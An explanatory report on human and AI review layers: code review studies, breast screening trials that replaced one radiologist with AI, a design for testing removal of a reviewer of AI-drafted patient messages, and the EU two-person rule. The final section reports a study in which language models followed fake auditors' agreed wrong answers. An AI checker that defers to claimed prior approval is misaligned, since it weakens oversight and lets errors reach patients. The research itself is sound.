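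Planting known bugs avoids most of these problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted bugs. Some started from an AI-generated review and others from nothing. Developers given an AI review kept 89% of the issues it had raised and mostly commented on the same parts of the code. Those who started from nothing varied much more in where they looked. The AI review didn't help developers find more of the serious bugs.

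Today's AI models are much better at finding bugs, so that last result may be out of date. The narrowing of attention will probably last longer because it is a human tendency. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer at a company that used an AI reviewer worried that colleagues would ignore other problems, assuming "the bot would have written it". Reviewers who lose such a tool may start searching more widely again. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it lost a tool they had come to depend on.

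## Breast screening programmes that replaced one human reader with AI

Some breast screening clinics have gone further than most software teams by letting AI do a check that a second person used to do. They also have better data on what each check catches, because they record every reader's verdict and many missed tumours are found within a few years.

In double reading, two radiologists each examine a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and flag anything suspicious. If neither flags the scan, the clinic tells her the result is normal. If they disagree, many programmes ask a third reader to decide, which is called arbitration. In Sweden, a flag from either reader leads to a consensus discussion, in which two radiologists either dismiss the suspicion or recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind,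 2026) describes double reading as standard in most organised European programmes. US clinics normally use one radiologist, according to RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*.

When AI replaces one of the two radiologists, each scan still gets a second check. Where the readings are blinded, the remaining radiologist never saw the colleague's verdicts. Cancers also stay as rare as before, at about five per 1,000 women, so the low-prevalence effect gives no reason to expect a change in vigilance. But the radiologist knows that a machine has taken the colleague's place, and the department has fewer scans to read. Some British services let the second reader see the first reader's verdict, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. In those services, replacing the first reader with AI also changes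 what the second reader sees.

Replacing one radiologist with AI can change a programme's results even if the remaining radiologist reads exactly as before. The AI may flag different scans from the radiologist it replaced, and the people who settle disputed cases may treat its flags differently from a radiologist's.

### A trial in which nobody lost a colleague

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test, ScreenTrustCAD, at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm and reported it in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit each read the scans of 55,581 women without seeing the others' assessments. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's marks. The investigators then worked out what each combination of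 readers would have found.

| Readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI would have missed eight cancers that only that radiologist flagged and found 19 that only the AI flagged. The consensus panel recalled 160 women whom only the second radiologist had flagged and 87 whom only the AI had flagged, so the AI arrangement produced fewer recalls despite 21% more flags.

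But both radiologists still read every scan, so the result for "one radiologist and AI" comes from a radiologist who knew that a colleague was reading the same scans. It estimates the effect of replacing one reader with AI if the remaining reader works the same way as before. This makes it a useful baseline, but not evidence about whether vigilance changes.

The trial also shows that the total number of cancers found depends little on the remaining radiologist. The AI alone found 246 cancers, and the radiologist's flags added 15. If the radiologist had become less vigilant without a second reader and caught only half of those 15, the pair would still have found about 253, slightly more than two radiologists did. The loss could be larger, because a less vigilant radiologist would also flag fewer of the cancers that the AI had found, and the panel might then dismiss some of them.

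In the effort model, working with an AI reader this good gives the radiologist a strong reason to put in less effort. A programme could therefore report excellent results even if its radiologists looked much less carefully than before.

### The hospital after June 2023

The same hospital replaced one of its two readers with the AI in June 2023. A Lunit announcement in Imaging Technology News (2024) compares screening from July 2018 to March 2019 with screening from July 2023 to March 2024. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* adds the flagging rates and reports that the radiologist doesn't see the AI's reading. The trial's figures predict the results if radiologists kept reading as before.

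| Measure | Trial, two radiologists | Trial, one radiologist and AI | Hospital before | Hospital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans flagged | 7.4% | 8.9% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Women recalled | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Share of flagged scans that led to recall | 40% | 31% | 38% | 29% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 15% | 17% | 17% | 22% |

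In *One AI, one radiologist*, Nicholls reports later figures from a talk Dembrower gave in September 2025, with recalls down 26% and cancer detection up 12.2%.

These results are good for patients, but they don't show how carefully the remaining radiologist reads. Nobody appears to have published that reader's own flagging rate, reading time or missed cancers before and after the change, or a full peer-reviewed comparison of the two periods.

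The combined flagging rate gives a rough clue. In the trial, scans that the AI had passed but the first radiologist flagged made up 3.3% of all scans. If the AI still flagged 5.7% of scans after June 2023, the radiologist's additional flags fell slightly, to 3.0%. But the AI's own rate may have changed, as can happen. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 British study of a Google system, found that a threshold chosen on old scans needed resetting when the AI ran live. A fall of 0.3 percentage points in the Stockholm AI's flagging rate would account for the whole difference.

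The evidence from reading time is no clearer. According to the announcement, overall reading time fell by more than 36%. Dropping one of two readers should halve the time spent on initial readings, so if the figure covers only those, the remaining radiologist now takes about 28% longer over each scan, which would suggest extra care. But consensus discussions have become more frequent, and the figure may include them. If each discussion takes as much radiologist time as five readings, the remaining radiologist slowed down by only 8%, and if it takes as much as ten, the radiologist sped up by 12%.

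The rise in cancers found could be chance. At the pace of the trial, the clinic would have screened about 37,000 women in each nine-month period and found roughly 176 cancers before the change and 202 after it. The pandemic also fell between the two periods, and it delayed screening in many places, which may have left more tumours to find. The fall in recalls is too large to be chance, but much of it appears from the table to have come from the consensus discussions, where radiologists dismissed a larger share of flagged scans.

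Workload may also have had an effect. Dembrower said that the change had ended evening and weekend overtime, and rested radiologists may find more cancers than tired ones even if they did not react to the loss of a colleague. Dembrower also told Nicholls that colleagues had been sceptical at first, which could have kept them careful in the early months. If so, their reading in 2023 may be a poor guide to how they will read once they trust the system.

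### How the panel treated flags from the AI

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis by Dembrower's team of the trial's consensus discussions. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Who flagged the scan | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
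| AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by only one radiologist, yet a flag from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often. The panel also recalled women flagged by both radiologists more often than women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, but among the women it recalled, cancer was ten times as common in those flagged by the AI and one radiologist.

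Dembrower's team suggests that radiologists rely less on AI than on a colleague, and notes that the AI may react to signs that radiologists find less obvious. The high cancer yield among recalled women doesn't prove that the panel dismissed too many AI flags. If most flags are plainly harmless and a few are plainly alarming, a sensible panel will recall few women and find cancer in many of them. The proper test is how many of the dismissed women later turned out to have cancer.

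*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) supports a more charitable view of the panel. In this evaluation, called GEMINI and carried out in Aberdeen, Scotland, radiologists reviewed 1,345 scans that the AI had flagged after ordinary double reading had passed them. They recalled 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 had cancer, almost the same proportions as in Stockholm. They dismissed more than half of the other scans because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Radiologists also dismiss correct flags from each other, since four of the 11 cancers had already gone through arbitration before the AI flagged them.

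In the Stockholm trial, the panel also knew that two readers had judged any scan flagged only by the AI to be normal. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the panel more likely to dismiss the flag. Once the hospital dropped a reader, only one reader had disagreed with the AI, so the same flag should carry more weight. Removing a reader can therefore change the panel's decisions as well as the remaining reader's. It also makes the remaining reader's vigilance more important, because a second flag makes recall much more likely.

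### Second readers who see the first reader's marks

The Stockholm radiologists read blind. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when radiologists can see a first reader's findings. The researchers collected mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI system acted as first readers. Four other radiologists then read every woman's scans with boxes drawn around whatever the first reader had found suspicious, and could accept, dismiss or add boxes.

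The investigators randomised whether the boxes came from the AI or a human, and separately whether the second reader was told the source. They used the same style of box for both so that the source wasn't obvious. They scored each breast separately, which produced 1,760 readings.

| | AI read first | Human read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 83.6% | 84.3% |
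| Sensitivity after second reading | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| First reader's specificity (share of healthy breasts passed) | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Specificity after second reading | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Final decisions were worse when the AI read first, mainly because this AI raised so many false alarms. But the second readers were more critical of the AI than of human first readers. When Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reader had been equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The gain came mostly from second readers dismissing false alarms.

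This scepticism led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but they dismissed none that a human had marked. About 184 of the readings in the AI group involved a breast with cancer, so the dismissals lowered sensitivity by roughly seven percentage points, more than the gap between 85.2% and 90.7%. Second readers apparently found cancers the AI had missed at least as often as those a human had missed, but lost that advantage by dismissing correct marks.

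Second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they were told whether that reader was an AI or a person, and in 13.6% when they weren't. According to the paper's summary, the improvement came from knowing that the reader was an AI, but the detailed results appear to combine AI and human first readers, so knowing that a mark came from a person may have helped too. Disclosure didn't noticeably increase how often readers rejected the AI's correct marks, which happened seven times with disclosure and six times without.

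In the circuit-board experiment, people became less attentive after a robot's inspection, which seems to conflict with this result. The machines' reliability may explain the difference. The robot had seemed faultless at first, whereas this AI flagged more than a quarter of healthy breasts, and the radiologists had read a summary of its typical errors beforehand. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study whose findings fit this explanation. Its investigators advised AI companies to focus on avoiding false reassurance, because readers may dismiss a false alarm.

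False reassurance was a problem here too. The second readers found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers missed. Assuming the second readers would have missed 14% of all cancers on their own, as the first readers did, their 62% miss rate on these 52 gives a THERP weight of 0.55, just above high dependence. Some of these cancers were small or faint and would have been hard for anyone to see, so the weight doesn't show how much the missing box itself misled people.

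The experiment can't show how a radiologist reads when the other reader is removed, because all four second readers always read after someone else. Nearly two in five of the women also had cancer, whereas a reader in a real clinic may see hundreds of normal scans for each cancer. Both the scepticism and the reliance on the first reader could be quite different there.

### Why old scans can't show a new habit

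Much of the research on replacing a reader uses stored mammograms. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used 249,402 Danish screenings with both radiologists' original verdicts, and replaced one verdict with the AI's. Where the AI disagreed with the remaining radiologist and no arbitration had occurred, the study simulated an arbitration decision with the original arbitrator's accuracy.

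Replacing the first reader with AI made no clear difference to sensitivity, while replacing the second lowered it by about 1.6%. The second readers were more experienced, so the programme lost more by giving up their verdicts. This finding is useful for choosing which reader to replace, but it assumes that the remaining reader would behave the same way. A radiologist who passed a scan in 2016 knew that a colleague would also read it, and the simulation reuses that verdict as if AI had been the only other reader. In terms of the compensation measure used for drivers, the simulation assumes that f is 0.

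Elhakim and colleagues acknowledge that the real effect, including any tendency to rely too much on AI, is unknown. GEMINI has the same limitation. It ran the AI live as an extra check but only simulated the arrangements in which the AI replaced a reader. De Vries and colleagues say they couldn't fully assess changes in human behaviour.

Simulated arbitration is another weakness. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that the effect of using AI as an independent reader ranged from 20% fewer recalls to 90% more, depending partly on how programmes settled disagreements. A wrong assumption about how arbitrators will behave could easily hide a moderate change in the remaining reader's behaviour.

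GEMINI also provides weak evidence that radiologists respond to being checked. During the evaluation, ordinary double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site, while recalls fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have read better because they knew about the study. An AI that would expose their misses could have affected them in the same way that a watching colleague affected Cymek's first inspectors. Pandemic delays are at least as likely to explain the extra cancers, though they don't explain the fall in recalls.

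### MASAI and the programmes that use AI to divide the work

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system that used AI to choose whether one or two radiologists read each scan and to mark suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI system cut the reading workload by 44.3% in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

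*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one, are the closest measure a programme has of the cancers it missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, so a modest increase with AI remains possible but a large one does not. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

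Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000 women. Based on the sensitivity and interval cancer rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 therefore wouldn't have surfaced before the next screening, though finding them early may still help the women concerned.

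In MASAI, thousands of women had one radiologist instead of two, and interval cancers didn't clearly rise. This puts a limit on how much harm any drop in vigilance could have done. It doesn't show whether the radiologists compensated for the missing colleague, carried on as before or relied heavily on the AI, because the AI's marks and risk scores could have offset a drop in vigilance. A radiologist who knows that the AI has rated a scan low-risk also has a reason to read it quickly, whether or not a second radiologist will read it.

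PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without, with almost the same recall rate. It tested AI as an aid to radiologists, so it provides little evidence about how a radiologist performs when AI replaces the second reader. In the United States, where only one radiologist read each mammogram, Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 screenings before a clinic added an AI tool with 24,520 afterwards. They found no significant change in recalls or detection, according to AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. The tool may have added little, or its help may have offset some loss of attention. At around five cancers per 1,000 women, each group would contain little more than 100 cancers, too few to rule out a worthwhile gain.

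*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger British trial, which is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test AI in place of the second reader. Its overall detection rate will have the same ambiguity as Stockholm's. But the trial is large enough that the investigators could follow individual radiologists through the change and compare them with colleagues who still read in pairs. They could measure how often each radiologist flags scans, how long each reading takes, and how many interval cancers occur in women whose scans the radiologist had cleared.

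## Planning and testing layers of human review for AI outputs

Few organisations could run a trial as large as the British one, but many could test a change to their own reviewing before making it permanent. For example, a clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages might want to drop the first of its two reviewers. That reviewer, perhaps a nurse, reads and corrects each draft before a clinician reads, edits and sends it.

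A clinic that drops a reviewer may be hoping for savings that the AI hasn't delivered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations suggesting that doctors may need longer to edit a draft than to write the reply themselves. For some kinds of message, the clinic might save more by dropping the AI draft than by dropping the reviewer.

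### Two unreliable forecasts

Suppose the AI drafts 1,000 replies a week and 50 of them contain a harmful error. Working alone on the same raw drafts, the first reviewer and the clinician each find 60% of these errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of the errors, or eight a week, get past both of them and reach patients. But the two people may tend to miss the same errors. At high dependence on the THERP scale, the clinician misses 70% of what the first reviewer missed, and 14 errors a week reach patients.

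| | Unrelated misses | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reaching patients now, per week | 8 | 14 |
| After removal, if the clinician still finds 60% | 20 | 20 |
| After removal, if the clinician improves to 70% | 15 | 15 |
| Rate the clinician needs to make up for the loss | 84% | 72% |

The same two detection rates could therefore mean anywhere from one to 12 extra errors a week. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right current total if the clinic measured the clinician's rate on errors the first reviewer had already missed. But that rate is a poor guide to how the clinician would do alone, because the clinician would also see the easier errors that the first reviewer now catches.

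It is also unsafe to assume that the clinician will compensate by checking more carefully. The responses implied by the laboratory comparisons ranged from full compensation to a change that made the loss worse. A busy clinician may also have no time for extra checking. Removing the first reviewer does not change the clinician's trust in the AI. One of the Dartmouth researchers says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one", so a fluent draft may reassure the clinician as much as a colleague's approval did.

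### Reviews that exist mainly on paper

The clinic also needs to know what its reviewers do now. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors often invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. A policy that reads "a human reviews every reply" omits the same details. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test such a policy, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. The clinic can use a checklist to confirm that it has a reviewer, but it needs an experiment to measure how many errors that reviewer finds.

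Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment of this kind with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person did six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect that the automatic tests missed, so people could find it only by reading the code or trying their own examples. The instructions warned them that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

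They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at least four out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. The clinic might therefore learn a little by asking clinicians whether they checked a draft more thoroughly than usual, but almost nothing by asking whether they are confident in it.

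Computer activity was also misleading. People who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of that time must have gone to repairing the defect.

### Setting up the removal test

The clinic can randomise either drafts or teams. If it randomises drafts, each clinician receives some that the first reviewer has checked and some that nobody has. Each clinician is then compared with themselves, so the study needs fewer people. But clinicians who keep switching between the two kinds of draft have little chance to lose old habits, and may find time for the unreviewed drafts by skimming the others. Randomising whole teams for several months is closer to the change the clinic is considering.

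The clinic can label each draft to show clinicians whether anyone has reviewed it. By varying the label separately from the review, the clinic can learn why clinicians' behaviour changes.

| Condition | Does the first reviewer check the draft? | Label the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Reviewed |
| Label only | Yes | Not reviewed |
| Full removal | No | Not reviewed |

If clinicians find more errors in the label-only condition than in the normal one, believing that a check is missing has made them more careful. Any further rise under full removal would probably come from seeing errors more often. The false "unreviewed" label doesn't endanger patients, because it can only make clinicians more cautious than necessary. Clinicians should agree beforehand that some labels will be false, although this may make them trust the labels less and so shrink the effect. Putting a "reviewed"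 label on an unreviewed draft would test an unannounced removal, but the clinic could justify this only if someone else checked each message before it went out.

The clinic then plants some known errors in the raw drafts, before any human review, to measure the joint detection rate. It plants others after the first reviewer has finished, to measure the clinician's own detection rate. Each planted error should appear equally often in every condition, because errors can differ widely in difficulty. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If one team happened to receive more of the easy errors, the imbalance could easily hide or mimic a ten-point change in vigilance.

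The clinic should count a planted error as detected only if the final message no longer contains it. Counting edits would not measure detection, since clinicians edit nearly every draft they use and can rewrite the greeting while leaving the wrong dose in place. The clinic should also record false alarms, meaning changes to advice that was already correct, in case clinicians have become more suspicious but no better at finding errors. Other clinicians can judge a sample of edits without knowing which condition each came from.

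A test of removing one review layer should last for months, with separate results for each month, because any extra care the remaining checkers take may fade, as Swedish drivers' caution apparently did after the switch to driving on the right.

### How many planted errors?

Suppose clinicians find 60% of planted errors when a first reviewer has seen the draft, and the clinic wants to know whether that rises to 70% when nobody has. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the number of errors needed in each arm of the test is about

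n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.7, so n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 errors per arm. The number rises quickly for smaller differences. Distinguishing 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500 errors per arm, while distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80.

Deciding whether the removal is safe is harder than detecting a change in vigilance. Suppose the clinic will accept a joint detection rate up to five points lower than before, and the true rate is 80% with or without the first reviewer. The clinic would need about 1,000 errors per arm to have the same 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than five points.

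These numbers assume that planted errors are independent, which is roughly true if the clinic randomises drafts. If it randomises teams, some will have better checkers than others, so the test will need more planted errors. If differences between clinicians account for 5% of the variation in detection and each clinician receives m planted errors, the total must be multiplied by 1 + 0.05(m − 1), ignoring any further similarity within teams. With ten clinicians per arm, even an unlimited number of planted errors would provide no more information than 200 independent ones, so the test could never reach its target. With 30 clinicians per arm, about 27 errors each would be enough, or 810 per arm.

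A clinician who reads 20 drafts a day, with one planted error in every 100 drafts, would see one planted error a week. At that rate, the test would take about six months, which is also long enough to see whether extra care fades. A small clinic would have to join with others, randomise drafts instead of teams, or settle for detecting only a large change.

The clinic should set its stopping rule before the test begins. It might compare the joint detection rates every month and restore the first reviewer if the single-reviewer arm is worse at a significance level of 0.001. The level is strict because a clinic that checks repeatedly at the usual 5% level will often stop over a chance dip. Suppose the clinic randomises drafts and plants 150 errors in each arm. If the two-layer arm catches 120 and the single-reviewer arm catches 90, the test would end. If the single-reviewer arm catches 105 instead,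 the test would continue. A real error that seriously harms a patient should trigger an immediate review, whatever the results for planted errors.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Airports offer a practical precedent called threat image projection, in which software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of bags. The weapon is never in the bag, so missing it endangers nobody. The software then tells the screener that the weapon was fictitious, and the screener can examine the real image before the bag moves on.

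The clinic can similarly plant an error in a working copy of a draft. When the clinician presses send, the software blocks the message, reveals the planted error and returns the original draft for a fresh reading. The program that sends messages should separately block anything with a test tag, in case the reviewing screen fails. Someone should check each day that every planted error is accounted for. The working copy must stay out of the medical record.

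With messages, unlike X-ray images, a clinician may act on a false statement before pressing send, for instance by changing a prescription. The clinic should therefore block orders based on a test draft until the software has revealed the error. It should also leave urgent messages out of the test, since reading a draft twice delays the reply.

Invented patients would avoid most of these risks, but clinicians may recognise them as invented, particularly if they know their real patients well. Errors from the clinic's own past drafts make the most realistic test errors. Even these are probably too easy to catch on average, because the clinic knows only about errors that someone noticed.

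Revealing each planted error also tells clinicians how well they are doing, which can change how they check. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. These numbers are small and the tasks differed, but the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. The clinic should reveal errors in the same way in every condition and leave many ordinary drafts between them.

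Planting errors also makes errors more common in the drafts the clinician checks. With the first reviewer in place, 2% of these drafts contain a real error, and planting one error per 100 drafts raises the total share with errors to 3%. Without the first reviewer, planting raises the share from 5% to 6%. The test will therefore slightly understate how much removing the first reviewer changes the clinician's experience.

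### Changing the layers instead of removing one

Improving the two reviews may cost the clinic less than replacing one of them. The clinic could hide the first reviewer's verdict until the clinician has reached their own. In the laboratory, second checkers who couldn't see a reliable partner's verdicts didn't reduce their checking. Hiding the verdict is difficult here because the first reviewer's corrections are in the text. The clinician would have to read the AI's original draft, find the same errors again, and compare the two versions. This takes more of the clinician's time, which is the most expensive part of the process, and someone has to settle disagreements. The clinic could reserve this method for messages about medicines or new symptoms.

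The evidence for individual feedback is stronger. In the automation experiments, merely expecting it kept partners from easing off. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people the results of their first three programs before giving them three more, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice with the task may explain some of that rise. Their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after), so the feedback didn't make them better at judging their own work. Feedback requires planted errors or later audits, and clinicians may resent it if managers use the scores to discipline them.

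Another option is to give each layer a different job. Watson and Sides list poorly defined checks among the common causes of failure. The first reviewer could check names, dates and test results against the record and confirm that the reply answers every question, while the clinician judges the medical advice. Neither could then assume that the other had done the same work, but each error would have only one person looking for it. If each reviewer takes half the errors, the pair does better than before only if the narrower focus raises each person's detection rate above the old joint rate, which is 84% if their misses are unrelated and 72% at high dependence. Removing the first reviewer would then leave nobody assigned to find half the errors.

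Limiting the number of drafts gives the clinician time to take more care. At the software company that told its staff to double their output, the number of thorough reviews didn't keep up with the code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that AI agents can overload human oversight before anyone can intervene. A clinician who spends three minutes on each draft can check 20 in an hour. If each draft takes four minutes once the first reviewer has gone, the clinician can check only 15. The clinic must then pay for another 20 minutes of the clinician's time, make patients wait longer, or accept quicker checks. It should subtract this cost from the savings it expects from removing the first reviewer.

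The clinic could also remove the first reviewer in stages, starting with messages about appointments and leaving those about medicines until last, much as the Michigan hospital kept double checks for its most dangerous drugs. Before the first stage, the first reviewer and the clinician could read the same drafts separately for a few weeks while the clinic counts the errors that only the first reviewer finds. Removing the reviewer in stages limits the harm from a mistake and keeps trained reviewers available in case the clinic has to reverse the change. But it takes longer, and early results may not predict later ones. Clinicians who know that a colleague still checks three-quarters of the drafts may keep relying on that colleague out of habit, and a clinician who copes well with 20 unreviewed appointment messages a week may not cope with 100 unreviewed messages about medicines.

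### A law that requires two people

European law will soon require at least two human reviewers for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from their faces, voices or similar features without their active involvement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

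The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a stadium that compares camera footage with a database after an incident to find the offenders. The rule doesn't cover unlocking a phone with one's face or an identity check in which the person knowingly takes part. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a mistaken match could do some of the most damage in these settings.

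An amending regulation signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex postponed the Act's high-risk obligations, which Chaturvedi and colleagues describe as having applied since 2 August 2026. Article 14(5) now applies from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

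The word "separately" suggests some independence, but the Act doesn't define it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that both people may come from the same organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator. It adds that the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Neither the Act nor the recital says whether the second person may see the first one's decision. By contrast, Watson and Sides quote one definition of independent verification in which the checker is separated from the original action by both time and distance.

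A log could therefore show two confirmations three seconds apart, with the second person doing little more than agreeing. Even if the two people never communicate, both start from the match the AI proposed, and a close lookalike could fool them both. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, since instructions to verify an automated aid made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulator. An organisation could test whether its second verifier adds anything by planting known false matches and counting how many that person rejects after the first has accepted them.

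### When the remaining checker is an AI

The clinic might also replace the clinician's first reading with an AI checker, or keep an AI checker after removing the human reviewer. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether language models reason worse when they believe others are checking the same problem. Each model had to follow a chain of three facts through simulated computer logs to find an identification number. Every prompt also suggested a wrong number. In some prompts, the model read that one or more AI auditors would correct its errors. When there were at least two auditors, it also read that they had already agreed on the wrong number.

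With background text from software projects, GPT-5.4 answered correctly every time when the prompt mentioned no auditors, but only 23% of the time when two auditors supposedly agreed on the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. In one comparison, swapping the order of two auditors' names raised accuracy from 37% to 61%.

Shehata and Li call this loafing, but much of it looks more like conformity. Mentioning a single auditor who had expressed no opinion changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and background text. The exception was GPT-5.4 with text from ordinary conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. If expecting help were enough to reduce the models' effort, accuracy should have fallen in more of the combinations. On the software texts, GPT-5.4's written reasoning also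 often included the facts that led to the right number, even when its final answer was wrong.

The auditors existed only in the prompt, they were always wrong when they agreed, and all three models are older than today's leading ones. Still, the result gives the clinic a reason to keep phrases such as "two reviewers have approved this draft" out of an AI checker's instructions. It could easily test the effect by giving the checker the same 350 faulty drafts with and without the phrase, along with some correct drafts to count false alarms. No patient would be involved, and if the checker keeps no memory between drafts, one version of the test would not affect the other. The clinic would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, because the three in the study responded so differently.
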